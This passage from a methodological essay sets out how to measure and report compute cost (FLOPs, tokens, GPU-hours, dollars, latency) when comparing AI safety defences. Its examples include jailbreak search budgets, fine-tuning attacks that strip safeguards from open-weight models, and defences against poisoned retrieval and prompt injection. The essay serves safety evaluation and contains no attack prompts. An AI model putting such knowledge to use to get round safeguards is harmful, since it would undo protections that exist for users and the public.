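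Even at $3 per GPU-hour, the longest of these runs would cost about $30, or 15 cents per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers. At this scale, a 20-fold increase in FLOPs is unlikely to deter anyone.

Some attackers have two budgets because they search for an attack on an open model and then use it against a closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by searching on Qwen2.5-0.5B and testing the resulting attacks on Qwen3-8B, where the attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. Nearly all the search compute comes from the attacker's own hardware, and the closed service receives only the final queries. *AdversariaLLM* handles such cases well by recording queries, elapsed time and FLOPs together, and by separating the resources for finding a prompt from those for sampling answers to it.

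### Attack compute as a share of pretraining

FLOPs make large models look robust partly because they are large. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, correct for this by dividing the FLOPs of an attack by the FLOPs of the model's pretraining. Suppose an attack runs A tokens through a model with N parameters, using forward passes only, and the model was pretrained on D tokens. By the standard estimates, the ratio is

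2NA / 6ND = A / 3D

The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio. The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so for them the ratio depends only on how many tokens the attack processes.

Howe and colleagues tested models mainly on classification tasks, such as recognising spam, and found that the effect of model size depended on the unit used to measure the attack. Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more steps than attacks on smaller ones, while the number of steps was similar across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Larger models in both families always took more FLOPs to attack. When the attack was measured as a share of the model's pretraining compute, larger models usually still took more, but not for every combination of family, task and attack.

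The ratio is less suitable for comparing model families. Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia. If an attack processed the same number of tokens on both, the ratio would be 60 times smaller for Qwen2.5, making it look easier to attack.

Howe and colleagues also compare the attacker's compute with the defender's, using the spam task to see how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender adds adversarial training. At every model size, the attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's compute by less than doubling its own. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

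This result compares growth rates, not total compute. The attacker's compute covers a single message, while the defender trains once for all messages. A spammer who needs to get a million messages through would need a million times that compute, unless one attack works on many messages.

### How long an attacker fine-tunes

Attackers can also fine-tune an open-weight model until its safeguards fail. Developers have proposed many ways to make models resist this, and tests of this tamper resistance have measured the attacker's budget in almost every available unit.

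*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) gives 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. It assumes that no attacker would use a large share of the pretraining compute, since they could then train their own model without safeguards. But the compute per step varies. *Token Buncher* (2025) notes that attacks on all the weights typically run for up to 250 steps and attacks with LoRA adapters for 2,000 to 2,500. It argues that the two take similar GPU-hours because LoRA trains only 1% to 2% of the parameters. That can't fully explain it, because freezing the other weights saves only about a third of the FLOPs per token. With equal batches, 2,000 LoRA steps would take about five times as many FLOPs as 250 full steps, so for the GPU-hours to be similar, the LoRA attacks must also use smaller batches or shorter texts.

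*Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, totaling 300 million tokens. That is 0.055% of the 550 billion tokens used to train each model. At the speed of the original training run, it would take about 9 GPU-hours, or $26 at $3 per hour. The paper says that this much fine-tuning is not a lot in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

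At the other extreme, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) assumes an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. At $3 per hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, enough to repeat the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining run 21 times. An attacker with that much money and the necessary skills could train a model of that size from scratch, so the original model's resistance to fine-tuning would hardly matter.

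The attacker also chooses the budget after seeing the defence. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (*A Few Steps Further*, 2026) applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. A success rate at one fixed number of steps would not show most of this, so Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and capability as training continues.

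### The same resistance in four units

Another approach is to report how much fine-tuning the attacker needs. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, every 50 steps, trained the model to predict some of the removed documents worse. They counted how many medical tokens an attacker must fine-tune on for the model to match one trained on unfiltered data.

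The first two columns of results below come from the paper. The other two use the standard estimate of training compute and the paper's figure of about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens needed (millions) | Compared with filtering alone | Trillions of FLOPs | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 | 3.1× | 260 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.47 | 4.1× | 630 | 0.010% |
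| 521 million | 1.58 | 13.5× | 4,900 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 2.09 | 20.4× | 12,900 | 0.010% |

From the smallest model to the largest, resistance grows about fivefold in tokens and 49-fold in FLOPs, but falls by about 40% as a share of pretraining compute. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that resistance improves with size, which is true in tokens and relative to filtering, but the results don't show an improvement as a share of pretraining compute. The largest model used a weaker setting of the method, which may explain some of the 40% fall.

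The absolute amounts are also tiny. At the processor speed measured for *Deep Ignorance*, 12,900 trillion FLOPs take 23 seconds on one GPU. A small fine-tuning run would be less efficient, but the attack would still probably take only minutes. The ranking of methods may depend on the budget too. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining on the two largest models, the method no longer beat a finer, token-by-token filter on medical questions.

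A defence can look much stronger when the attacker's budget is measured in time rather than tokens. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tests a way of altering a model's weights to slow down fine-tuning. An ordinary model matched the locked model's best result with 3.0 times fewer tokens when the attacker had 1 million tokens of text to repeat, and 8.3 times fewer with 5 million. In wall-clock time, the ordinary model was 66 and 181 times faster, so each token took about 22 times as long on the locked model. The paper attributes this slowdown to recomputation and slower backward passes, which means a count of tokens or steps would miss most of the protection.

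A count of training steps also leaves out preparation. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines resistance as the number of updates needed to bring the expected loss on the attacker's data down to a chosen level. It counts only updates after preprocessing, and requires any claim about compute to state the preprocessing separately. Otherwise, an attacker who used a large model to write better training data could appear to have a smaller budget than one who trained for longer on poor data.

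### Which unit fits which attacker

The best unit is the one that measures whatever the attacker would run out of first.

| Attacker | Likely limit | Unit to report |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a closed service | Calls before a ban, or money | Target queries, with token counts and dated prices |
| Searches on an open model, then attacks a closed one | Hardware for the search, calls for the attack | GPU-hours or FLOPs for the search, and target queries separately |
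| Runs an open model without changing it | Hardware | GPU-hours, with FLOPs for comparison across machines |
| Fine-tunes open weights | Hardware, or suitable training text | FLOPs and GPU-hours, with tokens and the share of pretraining |

For the last kind of attacker, unique tokens and processed tokens need separate counts. Someone with only 1 million tokens of harmful text can repeat them for as long as the hardware allows. A defence that requires 10 million processed tokens would therefore barely slow this attacker, while one that requires 10 million unique tokens might stop the attack.

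## Choosing a unit, testing it and reporting it

For an attacker, the best unit is the resource that runs out first. Choosing a unit is harder when comparing defences because the comparison matters to several people with different concerns. A researcher may want to know which algorithm does more with the same amount of arithmetic, while a provider has to pay for the machines. The first step is to write down the claim, because it determines the unit.

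| Claim | Unit | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| This algorithm uses computation better | FLOPs | Whether the total includes attention, recomputation and reading the prompt |
| This algorithm uses scarce data better | Training tokens | Unique and repeated tokens separately |
| Users will notice this defence less | Latency | The number of simultaneous users, and the slowest answers as well as the typical one |
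| This defence will cost a provider less | GPU-hours or dollars | The number of queries, and the date of the prices |
| This defence is safer against a given attacker | The attacker's own cost | What the attacker has access to, and what limits them |

The third column matters because costs measured in the same unit can still differ widely. Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas*, estimated the cost of running a 7-billion-parameter model under different requirements. The best setup for very fast replies cost $4.62 per million tokens, while the cheapest cost $0.106. The two setups used different GPUs, but the GPUs' hourly prices differed only by a factor of two. A claim about dollar cost therefore has to include how quickly users expect an answer.

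Researchers should also state whether they are comparing methods at a fixed budget or at a fixed level of safety. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that a score at one budget is less useful when scores keep rising with larger budgets. If a defence is still improving at the chosen budget, researchers should report a curve of safety against compute, because a single point would not show how much safety would improve if the compute were doubled.

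### One unit, several units or the unit of the decision

Researchers could avoid choosing a unit for each claim by always using the same one. Ehghaghi and colleagues make the best case for this with FLOPs. Always using FLOPs lets readers compare results across papers and prevents authors from picking a flattering unit. A single unit is clearly enough in some experiments. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), a paper on search methods for reasoning, reports tokens, model calls and running time but not FLOPs, because all its methods use the same model on the same hardware. Under those conditions, the total number of input and output tokens is nearly proportional to FLOPs.

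Using one unit for every comparison can give the wrong answer to a practical question. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on using language models to make decisions, calculated that having the model think before deciding multiplied the FLOPs by 2.3 to 4.4 and the price by 6.5 to 15. The price rose more because the paper priced an output token at five times an input token. A provider who budgeted from the FLOP figures would set aside too little money.

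Another policy is to report several units every time. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting quality against every available measure of resource use, without highlighting any. This shows where units rank methods differently, which evidence from outside safety suggests is common. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked language models by how efficiently they reason, using output tokens and then other units. It compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the output-token ranking was at least 0.987 for total tokens, but 0.27 to 0.90 for elapsed time across three tests and 0.33 for GPU-hours on a fourth.

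Reporting several units doesn't settle a comparison when the units disagree, though. If one defence uses fewer FLOPs and the other takes less time, readers still have to decide which to use, and authors can still put the more flattering number in the abstract. A complete report is also impractical, as Dehghani and colleagues accept, because it would need running times on all possible hardware. They advise authors to limit their claims to the setup they tested.

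The remaining policy is to use the unit that matters for the reader's decision, as in the table above. The comparison then answers a question that somebody has. But different readers face different decisions, so authors can choose the decision along with the unit. They can say their paper is about algorithms if their method is slow but uses little arithmetic, or about users if it is fast but uses a lot.

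It seems most sensible to report the main result in the unit relevant to the decision, give FLOPs beside it so that readers can compare papers, and publish a table of the raw resources each method used. The table is the most important of the three, because readers with a different decision to make can use it to calculate the result in another unit.

### When a change of unit can reverse a ranking

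The cost table also shows whether the choice of unit matters at all. Suppose methods A and B spend a_i and b_i in row i of the table. A unit gives each row a weight w_i. In FLOPs, for instance, the weight of a training token is 6N and the weight of a written token is 2N, where N is the number of parameters. The difference between the two totals is

C_A − C_B = Σ w_i (a_i − b_i)

No weight is negative, so if A uses no more than B in every row, A's total can't exceed B's in any unit based on those rows. Economists and engineers call this dominance.

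If A spends more in one row and less in another, some weights will favour A and others B. With two rows, where A spends more in row 1 and less in row 2, the totals are equal when

w_1 / w_2 = (b_2 − a_2) / (a_1 − b_1)

B uses less compute above this ratio, and A uses less below it. With more than two rows, a researcher can fix all but one of the weights and solve for the remaining one.

Measurements in *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) show both cases. The paper compares four defences for systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted false documents. All four ran on the same two GPUs.

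| Defence | Language-model tokens per query | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG | 1,466 | 1.6 |
| GuardRAG | 408 | 7.7 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 1,979 | 11.3 |
| RobustRAG | 1,476 | 12.0 |

GuardRAG uses fewer tokens and less time than ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG, so it ranks ahead of both however tokens and seconds are weighted. Compared with InstructRAG, it uses 1,058 fewer tokens but takes 6.1 seconds longer. If the two are equally safe, a developer should prefer InstructRAG when saving a second is worth more than about 174 tokens, and GuardRAG otherwise.

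The rule depends on three conditions. First, the rows have to be complete. GuardRAG filters documents by grouping similar ones together, which uses no language-model tokens, so a table with only a token row would have made it look best of the four. Second, each row has to describe the same kind of work for both methods. Tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters and tokens from one with 70 billion need separate rows, and so do tokens read and tokens written. Third, the unit has to be a sum. Latency often isn't, because the times of steps that run in parallel don't add up. A method that uses less in every row can therefore still keep users waiting longer if its steps run one after another.

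### A worked example in seven units

Suppose a provider has a model with 8 billion parameters and two ways of making it safer. Method T fine-tunes the model once on 100 million tokens. Method S leaves the weights unchanged and has the model write a 500-token check on each query. The provider expects 400,000 queries, and both methods make the model equally safe. The figures are invented.

S writes 500 × 400,000 = 200 million tokens, so by token count T is cheaper by a factor of two. In FLOPs the order is reversed:

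- T: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs
- S: 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 200 million = 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

The compute table has two rows, 100 million training tokens for T and 200 million written tokens for S. By the formula above, the ranking flips where a training token counts 200/100 = 2 times as much as a written one. The ratio is 1 when counting tokens and 3 when counting FLOPs, so T uses less compute in tokens and S uses less in FLOPs.

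Other units need more assumptions. For GPU-hours, NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* gives a fine-tuning speed of 33,437 tokens per second on one GB200 GPU for a Llama model of this size. For generating text, Lambda, a cloud company, reports 160,403 tokens per second on eight B200 GPUs (about 20,050 per GPU) when no user is waiting, and 128,750 (about 16,090 per GPU) when replies have to be fast.

| Unit | T | S | Cheaper | Further assumptions |
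|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 million | 200 million | T | None |
| FLOPs | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | S | All weights trained, nothing recomputed, conversation already read |
| Passes | 200,000 | 200 million | T | Training examples of 1,000 tokens, each run separately |
| Samples | 0 | 400,000 | T | The training text already exists |
| GPU-hours, no user waiting | 0.83 | 2.77 | T | Benchmark speeds apply |
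| GPU-hours, fast replies | 0.83 | 3.45 | T | Benchmark speeds apply |
| Added latency | 0 s | Up to 15 s | T | 30 milliseconds per token, user waits for the check |
| Dollars, rented GPUs | $2.49 | $8.31 to $10.36 | T | $3 per GPU-hour |
| Dollars, per-token prices | $50 | $40 | S | $0.50 per million training tokens, $0.20 per million written |

The pass counts differ by a factor of 1,000 because a model processes a whole training example in one forward and one backward pass, but needs a new forward pass for every token it generates. Counting one pass per token would give 200 million for both methods.

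Measured in samples, T's total compute is zero, but only because samples don't count training. Counting only training tokens has the opposite problem and gives S a total of zero, so neither unit works for comparing these two methods.

At the faster speed, a training token takes only 0.6 times as many GPU-hours as a written one, although it takes three times the arithmetic. To match T, S would have to write about 66,900 tokens per second on each GPU, 3.3 times the benchmark speed. The real gap is probably smaller than the table shows, because a check that reuses the stored conversation has much less to read than the benchmark's task. That task is to summarise articles, with an average of 778 tokens to read for every 73 to write, according to MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark. The writing test used less precise numbers than the fine-tuning test, which favours S.

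The 15 seconds of latency come from the benchmark's limit for interactive use, 30 milliseconds per token. Its limit for ordinary online services is 100 milliseconds, which would allow up to 50 seconds. A good system would be faster than either limit, but few users would accept even five extra seconds on every answer. The provider could avoid the delay by showing the answer before the check finishes, but would lose some of the protection.

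Either method can be cheaper in dollars, depending on how compute is priced. If the GPUs are rented, the cost follows GPU-hours. At the assumed per-token prices, a training token costs 2.5 times as much as a written one, which is above the flip ratio. In both cases, one hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would cost more than either method's compute, so the decision might depend on which method is easier to build and maintain.

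The FLOP result also depends on how each method is implemented. If T trains only small adapters and freezes the original weights, its FLOPs fall to about 3.2 × 10¹⁸, the same as for S. With full fine-tuning, they rise to 6.4 × 10¹⁸ if the software recomputes activations to save memory. S uses fewer FLOPs than full fine-tuning because it reuses the stored conversation, and it would lose that advantage if it had to process more than 250 tokens afresh for each query.

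The expected volume matters as much as any of this. T costs the same however many queries arrive, so the break-even volume is 200,000 queries multiplied by the weight ratio:

| Unit | Weight of a training token relative to a written one | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, fast replies | 0.48 | 96,000 |
| GPU-hours, no user waiting | 0.60 | 120,000 |
| Tokens | 1 | 200,000 |
| Dollars, per-token prices | 2.5 | 500,000 |
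| FLOPs | 3 | 600,000 |

The ranking of S and T depends on whether compute is measured in tokens or FLOPs only between 200,000 and 600,000 queries. Below 96,000 queries, S uses less compute in every unit in this table. Above 600,000, T uses less in every unit, so a provider with 10 million queries doesn't need to settle which unit is right.

### What to report

A paper that compares two safety methods should include:

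- the claim, and the unit that follows from it
- the cost table in raw counts, with unknown entries marked as unknown instead of zero
- totals in at least two units, normally the unit of the claim and FLOPs
- the flip ratio, if neither method is cheaper in every row
- the expected number of queries, and the break-even volume
- prices with their date, and any prices borrowed from another model
- hardware, software, numerical precision and load for every measured time
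- uncertainty in both safety and cost
- the date on which the researchers fixed the unit

Costs reported as zero need particular care because they can hide differences in compute. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) lists two defences that run locally at $0.00 per 1,000 queries and a third, which calls a language model, at $12.50. The paper states that its table doesn't price local hardware. One local defence handled about 400 queries per second and the other about 13, a 30-fold difference that the two zeros don't show. If the slower one fully occupied a GPU at $3 an hour, 1,000 queries would cost about 6 cents. That is still far less than $12.50, so the main conclusion holds.

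Percentages should be reported with the absolute figures. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) measures a defence for AI agents that accounted for 4.3% of all tokens but 40.2% of the running time. Its share of the tokens varied from 2.7% with one agent to 7.2% with another, although it used 26,000 to 28,000 tokens with each. The share was lowest with the first agent because that agent used the most tokens for its own work.

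*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) is a good example of how to report prices and timings. It dates its prices to January 22, 2026, and publishes its token counts. It measures latency after a warm-up period and reports the 95th and 99th percentiles as well as the median, so readers can see how long the slowest requests take. Using a similar model's price is acceptable if the paper discloses it. *SafeMCP* (2026), for instance, found no price for one of its guard models and used the price of a slightly larger one. It also counts only input tokens, which is reasonable for agents that reread a long history at every step but would be misleading for a guard that writes long explanations.

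Papers that report a time should state exactly what it covers. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes time measured at the user's end, which includes the network, from time measured at the server. It also lists the treatment of failed responses as an issue. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, one model appeared unusually slow because the figure was the time from submitting a batch of requests to getting it back, not the time the model spent running.

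Small differences in time may reflect only the age of the software. Lambda's benchmark result was up to 9% better than the previous round's best on the same hardware, and the company attributes the gain entirely to six months of software updates. If two defences run on different software and their speeds differ by less than 9%, they should count as equally fast.

Researchers also have to measure safety on the same configuration they timed. Tumkur and colleagues tested a compressed key-value cache that ran at normal speed but got none of 200 maths questions right. Anyone comparing setups by speed alone would have recommended this one, and a separate quality test with the ordinary cache would have missed the failure.

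Uncertainty in compute is easy to report when it comes from a known assumption. Ehghaghi and colleagues weren't sure how much arithmetic to count for the backward pass in their gradient attack, so they repeated the calculation, counting it as two, three and four forward passes. The total changed by about 1% for large models and 5% for the smallest. The same approach works for the flip ratio. In the worked example, the FLOP weight of a training token could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 4, and the ranking flips at 2, so S probably uses fewer FLOPs but might only tie.

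Uncertainty in safety is often larger. If an attack succeeds on 5 of 200 requests, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. Two defences that both score 2.5% may therefore have true rates that differ severalfold, so equal scores are a weak basis for comparing their compute. Testing both defences on the same requests and comparing the results request by request reduces this uncertainty. Mirzaei estimates that the intervals in his comparisons of reasoning methods would have been about 40% wider without such pairing.

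### Fixing the unit before seeing the results

A single experiment can produce 56 compute comparisons if there are seven units to choose from and the judge, the prompt and the tuning runs can each be counted or left out. If researchers look at all 56 and publish one, readers can't tell how much the result depends on these choices.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes the same problem in research that treats language models as experimental subjects. To illustrate it, she ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimate. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the model, the prompt and other reasonable choices. She proposes that researchers publicly commit to their methods before collecting data, and her template includes the compute budget (token limits, time limits and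 the number of retries). She counts the budget as part of the experiment because more tokens can change how an agent behaves as well as how well it scores.

The template would suit comparisons of safety methods if it also included the unit, the rows of the cost table, the conversion factors and the expected number of queries. Researchers may not be able to know all this in advance, since a pilot might show that a method needs a judge nobody had planned for. Vaccaro allows pilots but requires researchers to disclose them, including how many prompts and models they tried. A cost table is relatively easy to prepare early, because researchers can often estimate token counts from a short trial run without looking at the attack success rates.

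A team can make the commitment credible with little effort. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put its criteria, prompts and scoring scripts in a file before generating any data, and recorded a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the file. Any later change requires a new version, and results from that version must be labeled as such. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further by registering its protocol on March 25, 2026, then testing it on models that didn't exist at that date. A safety team could likewise fix the unit on today's model and run the deciding comparison on the next one.

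Reviewers can ask for this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that records which claim an evaluation supports and whether a public, dated plan existed before the evaluation was built. Such a plan rules out that researchers picked the unit because it gave the best result, though the unit may still be the wrong one.

### Signs of a unit chosen to suit the result

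Most papers have no such plan, so readers have to judge from the text. These signs should make them suspicious:

- The unit changes between tables without explanation, for example from FLOPs for training to seconds for deployment.
- The total leaves out a judge, a reward model or an attacker model that the method can't run without.
- The unit gives the authors' own method a cost of zero, as a count of samples does for fine-tuning.
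- The abstract gives a large saving in one unit, and an appendix gives a much smaller one in another.
- The overhead appears only as a percentage of a very large model's compute.
- The paper gives no query volume, although one method costs more in training and the other costs more per query.
- The new method runs on fast serving software and the baseline on a research library.
- The two methods use different settings for the same step, as when CAT got ten search steps and LAT eight.

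None of these proves bad faith. Authors may not have access to a provider's FLOPs, or may be following their field's custom. What they publish alongside the main result is often better evidence of their motives. Gupta and colleagues, for example, gave the voting baseline eight draws when counting all tokens would have allowed 19, but they explained the choice and also published results for 19.

Authors who have to choose a unit without a plan can choose the one that least favours their own conclusion. Mirzaei, who argues that self-criticism is a poor use of tokens, considered input tokens, latency and money but settled on generated tokens, partly because the methods he was criticising look best in that unit. If they lose even in that unit, a reader who prefers latency has no reason to doubt the ranking, because the samples in his baseline can run in parallel, while rounds of self-criticism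 have to run in sequence.
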